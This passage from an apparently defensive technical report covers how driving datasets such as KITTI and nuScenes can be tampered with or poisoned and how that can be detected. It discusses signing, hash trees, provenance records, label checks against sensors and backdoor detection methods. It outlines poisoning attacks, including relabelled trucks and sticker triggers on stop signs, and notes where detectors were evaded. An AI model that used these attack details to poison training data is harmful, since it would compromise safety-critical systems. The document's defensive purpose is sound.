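| Durham's repository | The depositors and probably its staff | MD5 list as a separate item | Who made each update and roughly when |
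| PhysioNet | Probably only its staff | SHA-256 list with the numbered version | Version numbers |
| KITTI's and nuScenes' buckets | Anyone with a key that allows writing | None on the public pages | None for the buckets |
| Hugging Face | The uploader and anyone with their write token | SHA-256 for large files | Every commit |

Hugging Face, an open hub, keeps a better public record than the official buckets. Users can download a dataset at a specific commit and get those files even if the uploader later changes the repository. This doesn't make the uploader trustworthy, but a lab that reviewed a BDD100K mirror in June can be sure of training on the same files in December if it requests the same commit.

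### What the hubs scan for, and whom they can warn

Hugging Face runs ClamAV, an open-source virus scanner, on every file at each commit. If it finds a threat, the repository's page displays a warning, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* documentation. Since October 2025, the site has also shown results for both models and datasets from VirusTotal, a service that combines many scanners (VirusTotal, 2025). A scanner from the security company JFrog also checks model files for malicious code (Hugging Face, *Third-party scanner*).

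Hugging Face lists the functions that a pickle file imports, according to its *Pickle Scanning* page. The list is useful for checking the pickled "info" files that many nuScenes users share. A function for running system commands would stand out, since an info file has no use for one. The site's automatic verdict is less dependable. In CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*, a researcher objects that Picklescan, the tool behind the verdict, only recognises functions on a blacklist, which can't keep up with new threats.

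None of these scanners checks labels. ClamAV compares a file's bytes with known patterns, almost 8.7 million of them in May 2023. That month, a Hugging Face user reported that ClamAV had identified a compressed file of text data as a Windows Trojan, probably because some of the bytes happened to match a pattern. VirusTotal mentions data poisoning among the risks to AI, but the tools it describes look for dangerous code.

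Kaggle doesn't seem to have publicly described what it scans datasets for, or any way to warn people who have already downloaded one.

Hugging Face's malware documentation doesn't describe such a warning either. It advises the owner to remove the suspicious file, after which the repository "will appear back as safe". Later visitors would see no warning on the page, and anyone who had already downloaded the file would have to find out some other way. After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face promised to contact affected parties directly, but that promise concerned partner and customer data. A reader asked under the announcement whether there was a feed for future security notices.

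Uploaders on Hugging Face can "gate" a dataset, so that people must share their contact details before downloading it. People can also use a webhook to get an automatic message when a repository changes. Both work only if someone sets them up beforehand.

### Signing the list

With a digital signature, users don't have to trust the host that stores the digests. The publisher signs a list of every file's path and digest, and the user checks the signature before comparing the downloaded files with the list. An intruder who replaces both the files and the list can't sign the new list without the publisher's key, so anyone can host the data, the list and the signature together.

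The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard signing format designed for AI models that can also include datasets. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes one small file that holds the digests and a signature over all of them. Sigstore's *model-signing* (2025), a free package that implements the format, is still labelled "alpha", meaning early test software.

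Sigstore is a signing service that lets publishers sign without maintaining a long-lived key. The publisher logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate for that identity. It records the signing in a public, append-only log, which publishers can watch for signatures under their identity that they didn't make.

The user still has to know whose signature to expect. IBM's *Signature verification* instructions for its Granite models, for example, give the email address that should appear. If the user doesn't check the address, someone could sign an altered model with their own account and the signature would still be valid. Copying the expected address from the download page also gives poor protection, because an intruder who could change the files could probably change the page. It is safer to get the address from the dataset's paper or the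 publisher's main website.

Signing is already in use for models. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle that signs models automatically as people upload them, checks the signatures and displays the result.

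Dataset signing lags behind model signing. Google (2025) listed it as a future goal in April 2025. In OpenSSF's July 2026 podcast *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, still spoke of it as something to add. The package treats a model as a folder of files, and Maruseac said it would need almost no changes beyond a new declaration of what it is signing. KITTI's maintainers could use the current version to sign a folder of their archives, although the signature would describe KITTI as a model.

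### A small hash tree

Checking a single KINECAL recording against the signed list requires the whole 107 MB list, because the signature covers all of it. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, reduces this to a few hundred bytes.

Take four KITTI label files, A to D, and pretend that digests are two-digit numbers. Let the digests be 17, 42, 8 and 93. To combine a left digest with a right one, use a toy rule and keep the last two digits of

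3 × left + 7 × right.

The pair A and B gives 3 × 17 + 7 × 42 = 345, which reduces to 45. The pair C and D gives 3 × 8 + 7 × 93 = 675, which reduces to 75. Combining these gives 3 × 45 + 7 × 75 = 660, which reduces to 60. The publisher signs only this last value, the root.

Suppose a student receives only file C, the frame with the invented pedestrian, and a proof consisting of two numbers, D's digest (93) and the result for A and B (45). The student computes C's digest, 8, combines it with 93 to get 75, and combines 45 with 75 to get 60. That matches the signed root, so the student knows C is the publisher's file without needing A, B or D. If someone had deleted the pedestrian and C's digest had become 61, the sums would give 34 and then 73, and the student would reject the file.

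The toy rule is easy to defeat. An attacker who supplies both the altered file and its proof could send 56 instead of 93, giving 3 × 61 + 7 × 56 = 575, which also ends in 75. With SHA-256 as the combining rule, the attacker would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts to find a substitute that works.

The proof needs one 32-byte digest for each level of the tree, or about log₂ *N* digests for *N* files. A proof takes 13 digests (416 bytes) for KITTI's 7,481 label files and 20 (640 bytes) for a million files. The saving hardly matters for KITTI's labels, since the complete list is only about 0.6 MB. Trees are more useful for large collections that people share in pieces. If Motional signed one root for nuScenes, a lab could pass on ten scenes with their proofs, and every recipient could check them against that root.

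A proof shows only that each file in a subset belongs to the original dataset. If someone shared a subset of nuScenes after removing every frame with a cyclist, all the remaining files would still pass.

### Forty-eight relabelled trucks

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, proposes a signed hash tree as a defence for vehicle data, after demonstrating an attack. The data comes from microphones at road junctions in Melbourne, about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles in six classes. Dahme relabelled some of the trucks in the training set as cars and left the sound alone. The attack success rate is

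(test trucks that the model takes for cars) / (all test trucks) × 100.

With 48 changed labels, a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the rate was 95.7% on average over three training runs. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

Dahme explains the steady accuracy with a bound. If a class makes up a share *β* of the data, misclassifying all of it can lower overall accuracy by at most *β*, and trucks are only 2.7% of the recordings. The bound holds if the attack harms nothing else. Misclassifying nearly all the trucks should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, but the reported loss was zero, so the unpoisoned model was probably already poor at recognising trucks. A program that always answered "car" would score about 84%. The 2% setting is also odd because it requires relabelling 192 trucks, and the training set had only about 182. Even the 0.5% setting changed a quarter of the training trucks.

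The attack would be harder to hide in a driving detector. KITTI's benchmark scores cars, pedestrians and cyclists separately, so a collapse in one class's score would be obvious unless the attacker had also altered the validation labels. Dahme's own comparison of defences lists per-class scores as enough to detect the relabelling.

The defence is more useful than the attack. Each sample gets a leaf in the tree,

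*ℓᵢ* = SHA-256(*idᵢ* ‖ *yᵢ* ‖ *h*ᵢʷᵃᵛ ‖ *h*ᵢᶠᵉᵃᵗ),

where ‖ means joining the pieces end to end, *idᵢ* is the sample's identifier, *yᵢ* is its label, and the other two are digests of the sound file and of the features computed from it. The training program recomputes the root before loading any data and stops if it doesn't match the signed one. Putting the identifier and the label in one leaf matters for driving data too, because PyTorch's KITTI loader matches images to labels by file name. In a tree over file contents alone, someone could pass off frame D's label file as frame C's, with D's valid proof.

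Dahme signs the root with ML-DSA-65, a signature method designed to withstand quantum computers, which could one day forge the signatures commonly used today. Driving datasets may stay in use long enough for this to matter, since people are still training on KITTI fourteen years after its release.

The tree does not protect against a corrupt labelling contractor, a possible attacker in Dahme's description, because a contractor changes the labels before anyone builds the tree. The publisher would then sign the 48 false cars along with everything else.

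### Records of where data came from

A signature identifies who approved a set of files. A provenance record states where the data came from and who changed it, which users of derived datasets often can't find out. Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing machine-learning datasets, added support for such records in January 2026. *Croissant 1.1* (2026), from MLCommons, the industry consortium that maintains the format, presents them as one of the main additions.

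MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) lets publishers record which dataset theirs derives from, which process produced a file, and who drew a particular label. The KITTI conversion on Hugging Face could name the official archives as its source, along with the program that converted them. LanceDB's version could then name the Hugging Face one as its source, so a user who found a fault would know which copies to check next. If the records also named each label's annotator, a publisher who discovered a dishonest annotator could find all of that person's labels.

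The specification makes SHA-256 digests optional for each file, though it strongly recommends them for datasets with versions. A SHA-256 digest has 64 characters, but several of the values given as SHA-256 digests in the specification's examples have 32, the length of an MD5 digest, and one has 40. The same archive also appears in two examples with different digests. The examples are only illustrations, but a program that checked downloads against their digests would reject every file.

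A Croissant file is also plain text that anyone can edit. A dishonest packager can falsely describe a dataset as a harmless conversion of KITTI, and an intruder can alter an unsigned record along with the data. Google described tamper-proof metadata as a step that would build on signatures.

The OpenSSF group is still working out how to combine the two. Each signed statement about a model now needs its own file, so a long chain of changes could produce dozens of files. Maruseac described a proposal to put all the statements in one document, one per line, but said its weakness is that someone could delete a line. If that line recorded that a third party had relabelled the cyclists, the remaining history would still look complete.

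Signed records would help most after a poisoning. Maruseac described loading them into GUAC, an OpenSSF tool that maps how software and data depend on each other, then marking a dataset as bad to get a list of the models trained on it. A lab could then retrain those models instead of guessing which ones were affected. The lab would need to have kept the records before the problem arose.

### Official guidance

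The most detailed government advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), written by the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and security agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends that publishers sign the original version of a dataset and that anyone who later revises it sign the revision. It also recommends keeping the dataset's history in a signed ledger that permits additions but no deletions, so that nobody can rewrite the history unnoticed.

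People who use other organisations' data are also advised to inspect a dataset before taking it in and to sign it themselves at that point. If the stored data later fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, they should stop the run and audit the whole database. A lab that did this with KITTI would be safe from later changes on its shared disk, even though KITTI's maintainers sign nothing, but it would still depend on having downloaded a good copy.

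The guidance also suggests that buyers require dataset providers to certify formally that their data contains no *known* compromised material. No public report documents tampering with KITTI, so its maintainers could truthfully sign such a certificate today, but it would not rule out undiscovered tampering.

The agencies call filtering out bad training data "a best-effort endeavor" and say that prescribing exact methods is impractical. They wrote the advice mainly for organisations that run AI systems, especially in defence, government and critical infrastructure. It isn't binding, so a university group that downloads nuScenes for a conference paper has no obligation to follow it.

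### What signatures leave open

Signatures and provenance records fail if an attacker breaches the signer's own systems. In the Ultralytics compromise, the first two malicious versions came out of the project's real release process, so they would have passed a check that they came from Ultralytics. Automatic signing has the same weakness. If a hub signs everything uploaded through an account, a thief with one of the exposed write tokens that Truffle Security found on Hugging Face could presumably upload a poisoned archive and get a valid signature for it. The public log would record the signing, but the account's owner would notice only if they were watching the log.

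Keyless signing means a publisher no longer has a secret key to lose, but it mostly shifts the problem to their email account. A graduate student's account may outlast their interest in the dataset by many years. The package also supports keys held on a hardware device, which a thief can't copy over the internet. Someone at the institute then has to keep the device, know the PIN and hand both over before leaving. Publishers who use ordinary keys need a way to tell users when one has leaked.

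Like a checksum, a signature doesn't remove mistakes already in the data, and it doesn't cover conversions such as Ultralytics' version of KITTI. Anyone who converts a dataset would have to sign the result and name its source, and users would have to decide whether to trust each person in the chain.

The largest gap may be that users don't have to check anything. Maruseac said of inspecting AI models that "Nobody is going to bother with checking", and proposed that hubs and frameworks verify models for users. A framework such as PyTorch would not load a model whose signature failed verification. Dataset loaders could work the same way, but PyTorch's KITTI loader doesn't currently compare even a checksum.

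Stronger hosting is still worthwhile. At the moment, one stolen key to a storage bucket might be enough to change a dataset for everyone who downloads it. If the maintainers also signed a list of file digests with a key kept on a hardware device, the thief would need that device too, or could fool only users who don't verify their downloads. Even a few users who do verify help the others, because one failed check reported to the publisher can expose a swap that thousands of people missed. An attacker might switch to derived datasets, which nobody signs, but each altered copy would reach fewer people.

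### What the four publishers have adopted

None of the four publishers appears to offer a signed list of digests for its dataset, though they have adopted other parts of curated hosting to different degrees.

| Dataset | Versions and changes | Digests | Whom the publisher could warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | One main release with a public changelog | None on the public pages | Registered users, but not people who used the bucket |
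| nuScenes | Marked as finalised | None on the public pages | Account holders, but not people who used the bucket |
| Waymo | Numbered versions with release notes, though one changed without a new number | None on the public pages, but Google's tools check for damaged transfers | People who accepted the licence |
| BDD100K | Deposited at Berkeley in 2021, then moved | An MD5 digest on a mirror, of unknown origin | Registered users, if their details moved with the dataset |

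Waymo has the most of these measures, some of which may exist because its licence is the strictest. KITTI and nuScenes would be the easiest to sign because their main files no longer change.

KITTI's server was restored in September 2026. If the maintainers had signed a list of file digests years earlier, they could have computed the digests of the files on the server before restoring it, compared them with the list, and told users within hours whether anyone had changed the data downloaded in August and early September.

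## Finding tampering when there is no trusted copy to compare with

A lab that can't get digests from the publisher can still collect copies of the dataset from several places and compare the digests of the unpacked files. For KITTI, the copies might be today's archives from the website, a colleague's download from 2018 and the 2022 deposit on Zenodo. The comparison takes little effort, and every file that differs needs an explanation.

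### Comparing independent copies

If two copies of a dataset match, probably nobody has altered either one since the two were last a single copy. Two people who downloaded KITTI from the same bucket in different years could therefore detect a swap made between their downloads by comparing them, but not one made before both.

Counting copies can also mislead, because several copies may share a source. LanceDB's KITTI was converted from a Parquet version, so it would repeat any label that someone had altered before the conversion. If a third site had copied either of them, a majority vote would reject the one clean archive. Agreement between two copies with separate histories is stronger evidence than agreement among ten from the same source, but many uploaders don't record where they got their files.

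KITTI can be partly checked by comparing its separate downloads. PSegs, an open-source project for working with driving data, found that every training frame in the object benchmark is a copy of a frame in the raw recordings, and the project provides tables that map one to the other. Of the 7,481 training frames, 3,098 also appear in the training set of KITTI's tracking benchmark. The raw recordings also have their own object labels for many drives. Someone who altered only the object archives would leave the original photographs and scans in the other downloads, but an attacker with write access to the whole storage bucket could change them all.

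PSegs computed digests of both the files and the decoded images and scans. A digest of the pixel values stays the same when someone saves a PNG again with different compression settings, which removes one source of false alarms. LanceDB's JPEGs are lossy, so the lab would have to tolerate small differences, and an attacker's faint pattern might be no larger than those. A sticker pasted onto a car should still stand out as a patch of large differences.

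Some copies differ from the official one because someone has improved them. In *Cleaned KITTI Dataset*, Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues (2026) offer corrected labels in KITTI's original format and folder structure, and warn that errors remain. A lab that compared this copy with an official one would find many changed labels and could mistake the corrections for an attack. An attacker could also hide a few changes among them. The researchers have published the errors they found, so a user can look for changes that aren't on the list. A bot has already proposed a Parquet version on the dataset's Hugging Face page, *clean-kitti-2d-object-detection*, and users would have to unpack that version before comparing it.

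### Checking labels against the sensors

A lab with only one copy of a dataset can still test whether its parts agree. The simplest test is to count the laser points inside each 3D box. If someone has moved a pedestrian's box 1.3 metres to the side, the box will probably contain almost none.

Neighbouring frames provide another test. If *x*ₜ is the centre of a box at one labelled moment, a program can compute how far it lies from the midpoint of the boxes before and after:

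*r* = |*x*ₜ − (*x*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ₊₁)/2|.

For a person walking steadily, *r* is close to zero, so moving one box by 1.3 metres raises *r* to about 1.3 metres. Labels in nuScenes are half a second apart, so an object accelerating at *a* metres per second squared has an *r* of *a*/8 metres. A car braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, therefore has an *r* of 1 metre without any tampering. The test works better for pedestrians than for cars, and an attacker could defeat it by shifting the object's whole track.

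Accidental labelling errors can also be large. In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) adjusted boxes to fit the sensor data and follow physically possible paths. They found boxes misplaced by up to 2.5 metres in two other driving datasets, Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes. Fast-moving objects were affected most. An alarm set at 1.3 metres could therefore go off for many vehicles in an untouched dataset.

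Objects that an attacker has added should be easier to find than moved boxes. Shuai and colleagues edited a delivery rider into nuScenes' front-camera pictures, but the matching laser scans would have no points where the rider appears. Parsons and Li added a cluster of 1,000 points to KITTI scans, but neither the photographs nor the raw scans a tenth of a second earlier and later would show a matching object. These checks would work even though Parsons and Li left every label correct. A lab that trains only on pictures would have to download the scans to run these checks.

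Other cameras can also reveal tampering. KITTI's two colour cameras are about 0.54 metres apart, so a person 15 metres ahead appears about 26 pixels further left in the right-hand picture. A person painted into only one of the pictures would be missing from the other. BDD100K has one camera and no laser, but each labelled image should match the frame at the tenth second of its video.

Sensors also disagree when no one has tampered with the data. *AutoVDC* (2025) uses vision-language models to check labels and lists 39 genuine errors in its KITTI test data. Some of these errors are boxes around objects that are almost completely hidden from the camera but may still be present in the 3D data.

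A deleted label doesn't create any disagreement between sensors, so someone has to notice that there is no box.

### How many frames to inspect

Suppose an attacker has altered a share *p* of the frames, and an auditor inspects *n* frames chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them is an altered frame is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*), which is roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small.

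| Share of frames altered | Frames to inspect for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The formula assumes a dataset much larger than the sample. If 0.1% of KITTI's 7,481 frames were altered, about seven would be affected, and an auditor who never looked at the same frame twice would need to check about 2,600.

The frames must also be chosen individually at random. In nuScenes, 0.1% of the 40,000 labelled frames is 40 frames, about as many as one scene contains. If an attacker altered a single scene, 3,000 frames drawn at random would include part of it about 96% of the time. An auditor who watched 75 whole scenes would look at the same number of frames but have only a 7.5% chance of choosing the altered scene.

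These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every altered frame in the sample. If the auditor recognises each one with probability *s*, the chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − (1 − *sp*)ⁿ, so an auditor who notices half of the altered frames needs to check about 6,000 frames instead of 3,000. For a clean-label attack with a faint pattern, *s* could be close to zero, and then no sample would be large enough.

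In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) had 11 people answer whether each box contained a pedestrian, at about 3.4 seconds per answer. At that speed, one person would need roughly 15 hours to check the boxes in 3,000 KITTI frames, or 100 hours for 3,000 nuScenes frames. These estimates don't include finding objects with missing boxes, which is slower because the reviewer has to search each whole image.

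### Honest errors in KITTI

The auditor would find many labeling errors even in a KITTI copy that nobody had tampered with. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues had people relabel all 7,481 training images, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. The number of labeled objects rose from 39,597 to 63,348. Three experts then inspected 600 random images and estimated that the original labels missed 41.5% of visible objects and the new labels missed 11.6%.

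Much of that gap comes from KITTI's rules rather than its annotators' mistakes. The researchers counted every visible object, including tiny ones and those in "don't care" regions. The number of errors drops sharply when only larger objects that the annotators clearly agree on are counted.

| Objects counted | Missing | Badly placed | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any size, at least 50% probability for the class | 22,710 | 7,167 | 1,026 |
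| At least 40 pixels high, at least 80% probability | 961 | 2,174 | 479 |

*From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller check, in which correcting 97 KITTI images raised the number of boxes from 566 to 955, with 430 added and 41 removed.

Penquitt and colleagues' 2025 study covered only pedestrians, in 1,497 of the images. It is often the better guide for a safety audit because it separates people inside "don't care" regions from those outside. Its figure of at least 18% missing or inaccurate labels includes boxes that overlap the person poorly. Under its strictest rule, which counts clear pedestrians at least 40 pixels tall outside those regions, annotators had overlooked 42 people entirely. If an attacker had deleted the label of one such pedestrian in each of 0.1% of the images, there would be 43 or 44 missing labels. Even an auditor who found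 them all could not tell from any single case whether the omission was deliberate.

Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets*, looked for wrong labels in KITTI. They cropped out all 51,853 boxes, including the "don't care" boxes, and used a pretrained model to turn each crop into a list of numbers. They flagged a crop when its label fitted poorly with the labels of the ten most similar crops. They did this with five different models, then inspected every flagged box by hand.

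Reviewers confirmed 1,722 errors, or 3.3% of the boxes. Of these, 1,195 had the wrong class, 197 were badly placed and 330 had other faults, such as a box with no visible object in it. All but 100 of the wrong-class boxes were labeled "don't care" but contained something a reviewer could identify. The total is a minimum, since nobody checked the boxes that the software didn't flag, and the best single model found only 655 of the 1,195 wrong classes.

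The method would be a poor detector of rare tampering. On a cleaned version of Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 43,294 boxes, each model flagged between 1,794 and 4,671 boxes, and reviewers found only 63 real errors among all the flagged boxes. The method also can't find a deleted label, because there is no box to crop.

Software that looks for missing boxes compares the labels with a detector's detections. In 2026, Penquitt and colleagues tested several such methods on real label errors in KITTI. The best one ranked the detections that matched no label by the detector's confidence. At its best setting, 57% of its suggestions were real errors, and it found 62% of the errors. The more elaborate methods, which had done well on artificial errors, did worse.

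A detector trained on other data is a better choice for checking labels, because one trained on a poisoned copy could learn to ignore objects whose labels the attacker had deleted. RT-DETR, trained on KITTI's original labels, scored 78.5 on them and 27.3 on the corrected ones, probably because it had learned to ignore the kinds of objects that KITTI leaves unlabelled. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector not tuned to KITTI, scored 29.2 on the original labels and 39.4 on the corrected ones.

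These results suggest looking first at large, nearby objects, where accidental omissions are much rarer. A backdoor also requires many altered samples that share something the model can learn. An auditor could put crops of the 961 missing objects side by side and look for the same unusual item on dozens of them. This check would miss an attacker who had deleted a few unrelated pedestrians, but those deletions probably wouldn't create a backdoor.

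Such detailed counts seem to exist only for KITTI. *The inconvenient truth of ground truth errors in automotive datasets* classifies errors in both KITTI and nuScenes, but nobody appears to have relabelled nuScenes, Waymo or BDD100K on this scale, so an auditor of those datasets wouldn't know how many errors to expect.

### Activation clustering and spectral signatures

Two well-known methods look for poisoned samples by examining how a trained model processes them. Both need only the suspect data.

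Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, tested their method partly on traffic signs cropped from driving video. They put an image of a sticky note on pictures of stop signs and labelled them as speed limits. The trained model classified both these pictures and real speed-limit signs as speed limits, but it recognised the real signs by their own features and the altered ones by the features of a stop sign plus the note.

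To tell altered pictures from clean ones, they recorded each training picture's activations, the numbers produced by the model's last layer before the answer. For each class, they compressed the activations into fewer numbers and used a standard algorithm to split them into two groups. This separated the altered pictures from the clean ones more than 99% of the time.

The clustering algorithm always splits a class into two groups, even when the class is clean, so the defender has to decide whether the split indicates poisoning. Clean classes tended to divide about evenly, while poisoned ones had a small group and a large one. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which covers medical images, treats the smaller group as suspicious only if it contains at most 35% of the class.

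Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give every picture a score instead. For each class, they take the model's internal numbers *R*(*xᵢ*) for every picture, subtract the class average *R̄*, and find the direction *v* in which the pictures vary most. The score is

*τᵢ* = ((*R*(*xᵢ*) − *R̄*) · *v*)².

If the altered pictures differ enough from the clean ones, they shift *v* towards themselves and get the highest scores. The defender guesses an upper limit *ε* on the altered share of the class, removes the highest-scoring 1.5*ε* of the class and retrains the model. On CIFAR-10, where 250 altered pictures in a class of 5,000 were enough to plant a backdoor, this method often removed all of them.

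The proof guarantees a separation when the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6*σ*²/*ε*, where *σ*² is an upper bound on each group's variance in any direction. At *ε* = 5%, the averages have to be about 11*σ* apart. If an attacker had altered 16 of KITTI's 4,487 labelled pedestrians, *ε* would be 0.36% and the averages would have to be about 41*σ* apart. The method can still work at smaller distances, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

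Later attacks often got past both methods. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) reports that at a poisoning rate of 0.4%, spectral signatures found between 6% and 45% of the altered pictures, depending on the model, and activation clustering didn't find two distinct groups. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poisoned pictures whose labels looked correct. The test specified which class to search. That class had 800 pictures, 100 of them poisoned, and the defence could flag 135. For most pairs of classes, it flagged no poisoned pictures.

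All these tests used classifiers, which give each picture one label. A single list of numbers for a whole road scene would mix the altered object with everything around it. A deleted label is even harder to find this way, because both methods search among the samples of one class, and a pedestrian with a deleted label no longer belongs to any class.

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes applying both filters to the regions that a detector proposes as possible objects, instead of to whole pictures. Nobody seems to have published a test of either filter on a driving detector trained on a poisoned copy of these datasets. Parsons and Li only argued that the filters would do badly against their attack.

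Recent defences for detectors mostly examine the finished model or its inputs. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a way to check whether a detector has a backdoor, but the defender needs some clean samples and must know how often each class appears in the training data. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* describes a way to look for triggers while the detector is in use. Neither method is meant to identify the altered training frames. *BadDet+* (2026) reports only one method designed specifically to remove a backdoor from a detector, and that method needs clean data and doesn't work on every detector design.

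A lab could avoid part of the problem by saving each labelled object as a separate crop, as Sieberichs and colleagues did, and training an ordinary classifier on the crops. Each crop would have one label, so both filters would apply. They might expose a group of cyclists relabelled as cars, but a deleted pedestrian would have no crop to examine.
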